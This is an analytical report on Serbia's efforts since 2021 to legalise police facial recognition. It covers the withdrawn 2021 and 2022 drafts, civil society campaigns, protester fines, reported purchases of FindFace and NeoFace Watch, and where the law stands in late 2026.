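The Ministry opened the first draft to public comment for three weeks in late summer 2021. The draft would have allowed biometric surveillance throughout Serbia, with software capturing and analysing faces in real time. The Ministry said in its explanatory note that the police needed a basis for using many data processing systems, above all video surveillance that automatically detects faces and number plates. It expected these systems to prevent crime and lead to more arrests.

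The Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia (NUNS) objected that the Ministry gave no figures to support this. In *Komentari i predlozi Nezavisnog udruženja novinara Srbije na Nacrt ZOUP*, NUNS also complained that the note left questions about the data processing open, and that the drafting group had not answered them at a public event in Belgrade on 17 September.

SHARE Foundation's comments, which it summarised on 21 September, focused on necessity. It said the Ministry had not shown why it needed to treat every resident as a potential criminal, and had not assessed in detail how the system would affect vulnerable groups, journalists and activists. EDRi wrote to the government that the provisions were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Delbos-Corfield, a French member of the European Parliament, said the technology would worsen the discrimination that marginalised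 people already face.

SHARE also warned that Serbia would become the first European country with permanent, indiscriminate surveillance of public spaces. That was an overstatement if Russia counts as European, because Moscow had been running live facial recognition across its camera network since 2020, but no EU member state had anything similar.

On 23 September the interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, announced that he was withdrawing the draft.

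### The 2022 draft

The second version was more detailed. The Ministry divided the subject between the police law, a companion law on data processing and records, and a new impact assessment. This version introduced the limits on whom officers could search for and the 72-hour limit on keeping facial images. It also distinguished between two kinds of search, as SHARE Foundation explained in its analysis of the drafts.

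An "automated" search would compare the faces of passers-by with a list in real time, and the Ministry would restrict it to particular places or to people picked out by "security profiles". A "semi-automated" search would use stored footage. An officer could run an unknown face from the footage against the Ministry's other databases to find a name, or trace where a known person had been. With images kept for 72 hours, the police could have reconstructed up to three days of somebody's movements around the city.

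The draft laws mentioned both kinds of search but did not define the difference between them. The definition appeared only in the working draft of the impact assessment, which the Ministry writes itself and could change without a vote in parliament.

SHARE had more influence on the details this time. The Ministry accepted some of its comments on a draft assessment from May 2022 and sent it a revised text on 21 November. Officials and civil society groups discussed the text on 30 November. In its *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022), dated 8 December, SHARE nevertheless repeated that it opposed any such use of biometrics. Biometric Update quoted Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy dismissing the new bill as a touched-up copy of the old one.

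The public consultation was to last three weeks, but the Ministry extended it when civic organisations asked for more time. After two public sessions, the government withdrew the bill on 26 December. It promised "broad consultations" to clear up doubts about a law it still considered important for public safety. In January 2023, Prime Minister Ana Brnabić called civil society groups and ministries together to discuss the disputed provisions. Soon afterwards, Toskić Cvetinović predicted that a new draft would appear at a politically convenient time.

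### What caused the withdrawals

SHARE described the first withdrawal as a key victory. In an account published by EDRi, it credited the citizens and experts around Hiljade kamera, partner organisations, members of the European Parliament and the press. It also called the 2018 data protection law a key precondition, since that law had forced the Ministry to submit the two impact assessments that the Commissioner rejected.

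Another reason, according to Vulin, was that President Aleksandar Vučić had asked him to withdraw the draft. Serbia was due to hold elections the following April, and a dispute over police powers was an avoidable risk for the ruling party.

The campaign and the coming election could both explain why the bill was dropped. A president has little reason to drop a bill before an election unless voters have heard of it and dislike it, and SHARE had spent more than two years making the cameras a public issue. But the election explains the timing better. Vulin withdrew the bill two days after SHARE publicised its objections, which is very fast for a ministry that had put up with the campaign since 2019. Electoral pressure explains the December 2022 withdrawal less well, because Serbia had voted only that April.

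The Commissioner's opinions better explain why the Ministry wanted a law than why it gave one up, since passing the bill would have removed his main objection. He kept some leverage because, even with the law in place, the police would have needed an acceptable impact assessment before switching the software on.

The European Union's debate on its AI Act probably helped SHARE find allies in Brussels. But the debate ran from April 2021 until 2024, so it cannot explain either date.

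Biometrics are harder to separate from the rest of the bill. SHARE Foundation acknowledged in December 2022 that experts and the public had contested a number of provisions on the powers of the police and the minister, while SHARE had focused on the biometric articles. Delbos-Corfield had asked only for those articles to be removed. The government withdrew the entire bill both times, although it could have deleted a few articles and kept the rest if facial recognition had been the only problem.

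The Ministry published the third draft in April 2026. According to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), this draft does not mention biometric technologies, and the Ministry removed the earlier references because of the public outcry. The Geopost is a Kosovo news site that publishes automatic translations, and this article appears to come from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), a group of investigative journalists.

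Other contested powers stayed in the bill. Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Statement concerning the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) objected that the police could ban movement in public places for 15 days after a large disturbance and extend the ban repeatedly. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) criticised new provisions that would let officers use sound, flash and smoke projectiles against crowds. The Convention considered the bill better than the 2021 and 2022 texts in one respect, because the minister would direct police work through general rules instead of individual orders.

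The Ministry conceded fully on the subject SHARE had pressed and only partly on the others. This is better evidence of the campaign's influence than the withdrawals themselves. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 2026 Serbia stood to lose EU money if it did not pass a police law by June, which gave the government good reason to remove anything that might delay the bill. The Convention attributes both withdrawals to public pressure, but its members were among those applying that pressure.

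Most likely, the campaign made the biometric articles too politically damaging to keep, and Vučić, with an election coming, decided when to drop the first bill. With the second bill, the breadth of the opposition probably mattered more than any single group's work.

### The fines that came by post

Between the two bills, the police used video under the existing law to identify protesters. Environmental protesters blocked roads in several parts of Serbia in late 2021, and some later received fines in the post. RFE/RL saw dozens of these fines, which stated that the police had used video footage to identify the recipients. Many protesters had shown their identity cards to officers on the spot, but others said nobody had formally identified them.

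The fines prove that the police identified protesters from footage, as Amnesty International had feared in 2020, but not that they used software to do it. An officer could recognise a local activist from earlier protests, read the number plate of a car at a roadblock, or compare a still with photographs that protesters have posted under their own names. These methods are slow but practical for dozens of people, and much less plausible for thousands.

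The Commissioner carried out an inspection after the fines, but no public finding established that the police had used facial recognition. The Ministry had earlier denied using the technology, and it did not answer RFE/RL's questions. It did not explain how officers had identified any of the people who said they had never shown a document.

The method may have mattered less to the people fined than the result. Someone fined weeks after a protest, without having spoken to an officer, learns that attending can have consequences even if the police do nothing that day. SHARE's argument about the deterrent effect of surveillance applies even without software, but software would let the police penalize far more people this way.

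### What public bodies bought

In an investigation with several local news outlets, BIRN found that a network of public institutions, not only the Ministry, had bought surveillance systems with a facial recognition function over the preceding three years. NUNS's *BIRN: Watch out, mass surveillance network* gives the example of 200 city buses in Novi Sad, Serbia's second city. Their cameras automatically send recordings to central software that can recognise faces and store up to a million personal profiles. According to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, which reports on a later BIRN study, the authorities kept installing cameras after the second bill failed.

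BIRN's Aleksa Tesic reported again on surveillance technology in Serbia in March 2026. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* summarises the finding that public bodies had put such technology into schools, hospitals and public transport with little regulation of its use. Experts told BIRN that combining facial recognition with audio recording, behaviour analysis and vehicle tracking could allow extensive profiling of citizens.

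Purchases like these do not prove that an institution uses facial recognition. Many camera systems now include the capability as one feature among dozens, and a hospital may buy one for its picture quality and never use that feature. But withdrawing a police bill has no effect on a bus company or a school. While SHARE's campaign concentrated on the Ministry's cameras, the same capability spread through institutions that few people were watching.

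The Ministry's own purchases are harder to trace. One is Griffeye, a Swedish program that sorts large collections of images and can also search for faces. Police elsewhere use it to investigate child sexual abuse. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan* reported in 2022 that the Ministry had not yet bought it. The Commissioner, Milan Marinović, expected the Ministry to keep trying and thought its use would be unlawful in Serbia. Maja Bjelos of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy later wrote in *Social Controls* that the police had acquired it despite public pressure, and BIRN has also reported the purchase.

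Griffeye works on files that investigators already hold, so its purchase is weak evidence about live surveillance. Those files can, however, include footage exported from street cameras.

The 2026 allegations are more serious. An anonymous source in the Ministry said that the police had bought and installed two programs for searching camera footage, The Geopost reports: NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, and FindFace, from the Russian company NtechLab. Both can compare faces with a database almost instantly. FindFace can also raise alerts in real time, filter footage by age, gender or apparent emotional state, and track whom a person meets. According to the US Treasury, Russia has used FindFace to monitor journalists and political activists.

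Some older evidence fits the source's account. The Ministry's procurement plan for 2019 listed an "NEC facial recognition system", though the Ministry never published a tender for it. The same year Qurium, a non-profit that investigates digital attacks, found a FindFace server in Serbia. In 2020 one of NtechLab's founders told Forbes that the company had clients in Serbia. However, the plan doesn't show that the Ministry bought the NEC system, and neither the server nor the founder's remark shows that the police were NtechLab's customer. Only the anonymous source connects both programs to the Ministry.

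One sentence in the Geopost's English text says that the Ministry itself confirmed that both programs are operational. This is almost certainly a translation error, because the sentence begins with a stray "spring" and the Serbian word *izvor* means both "spring" and "source". The article also says that the Ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

| System | Evidence of purchase | Evidence of live use on Belgrade's street cameras |
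|---|---|---|
| Huawei smart cameras | The Ministry's own statements and impact assessments | The Ministry denies using facial recognition, and nobody has shown otherwise |
| Griffeye | BIRN and Bjelos both report that the police acquired it | None. It searches files that investigators already hold |
| NeoFace Watch | An entry in the 2019 procurement plan and an anonymous source | The source says it is installed and working, but not on which cameras |
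| FindFace | A server in Serbia, a founder's remark and the same anonymous source | The same claim, again without naming the cameras |
| Systems bought by cities and public companies | BIRN's investigations of public purchases | None. These are separate from the police cameras |

If the source is right, the government's public claim that it had not acquired facial recognition software was false. According to Toskić Cvetinović, it gave people who asked this answer after the first camera purchases and was still giving it in early 2023. The claim was already hard to reconcile with the Ministry's 2021 statement that it had a system but was not using it.

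The allegation also makes the older denials less reassuring, because programs such as FindFace can analyse video from other manufacturers' cameras. The police could leave Huawei's recognition software off and send the footage to a different server. Inspecting the cameras and the software that came with them would not reveal this. The use of live facial recognition in Belgrade remains unproved, but it no longer seems far-fetched.

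### Where the law stands in late 2026

The Ministry held talks with civil society in early 2023 but did not form a new drafting group for the third draft until November 2024. The group consisted only of Ministry staff and had until the end of January 2025. In August 2025 the Ministry invited the National Convention on the European Union to discuss the text. The Convention refused, saying it was pointless to discuss a new law while the police were violating the existing one every day.

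The Ministry finally published the draft in April 2026 and allowed public comment from the 3rd to the 24th. Excluding Easter and weekends, that left 14 working days to read almost 300 articles, and the Ministry was consulting on two other laws at the same time. On 12 May it reported on the consultation but did not publish the revised draft.

One of the other two laws covers the Ministry's processing of personal data. It matters because in 2022 the rule on keeping facial images was in the equivalent companion bill, not in the police law itself. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Komentar BCBP na Nacrt zakona o obradi podataka u MUP u 2026* (2026) complained that the new text relied on the "passivisation" of data, an undefined term that appears in neither Serbian nor European data protection law. The Centre also wanted parliament to spell out each security measure in a separate article.

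Parliament adopted the third law in the package, on weapons and ammunition, on 10 July, as *Politika* reported. It is unclear whether the police law also passed, though this may matter little for facial recognition. If parliament passed the April text without adding biometrics, the police still have no express permission to scan faces in the street. If it did not pass the law, their legal position is the same as in 2019. But a law that omits facial recognition does not forbid it either, and SHARE has not obtained the moratorium it asked for after both withdrawals.

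The government that wrote all three drafts has since lost its majority. In the election of 25 October 2026, a list backed by the student protest movement won 140 of the 250 seats and Vučić's list won 103, according to Rakic's *Serbia’s new parliament constituted* (2026). Parliament met on 17 November and has 90 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to elect a government, or Serbia must vote again, according to Politika's *Конституисањем парламента почео да тече рок од 90 дана* (2026).

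There was still no new government on 4 December. In *Miroslav Aleksić* (2026), an item on the news site Naslovi.net, the politician of that name urges parliament to form one quickly because of the risk of abuses. He says a deep reform of the Ministry's staff and security work must come first, but does not mention cameras in the quoted remarks. A new minister could still settle much of the dispute about NeoFace Watch and FindFace by publishing the contracts and giving the Commissioner access to the servers.

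Facial recognition may also return to parliament as part of an artificial intelligence law. Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* (2026) reported that Serbia expected such a law by the end of the year, with provisions taken from the EU's AI Act. Like the 2021 proposal, the final European act bans live facial recognition by police but lets member states adopt exceptions. If Serbia copied both parts, it would have its first explicit ban, along with a list of exceptions.

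SHARE's most prominent recent work has been on phone surveillance. By the summer of 2026 it had confirmed that at least 14 people in Serbia had been targeted with advanced spyware since January, including students, activists and opposition politicians. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026) calls this the country's largest documented wave of such surveillance. SHARE can examine a phone for traces of an attack if its owner hands it over, but it has no comparable way to examine a police server.
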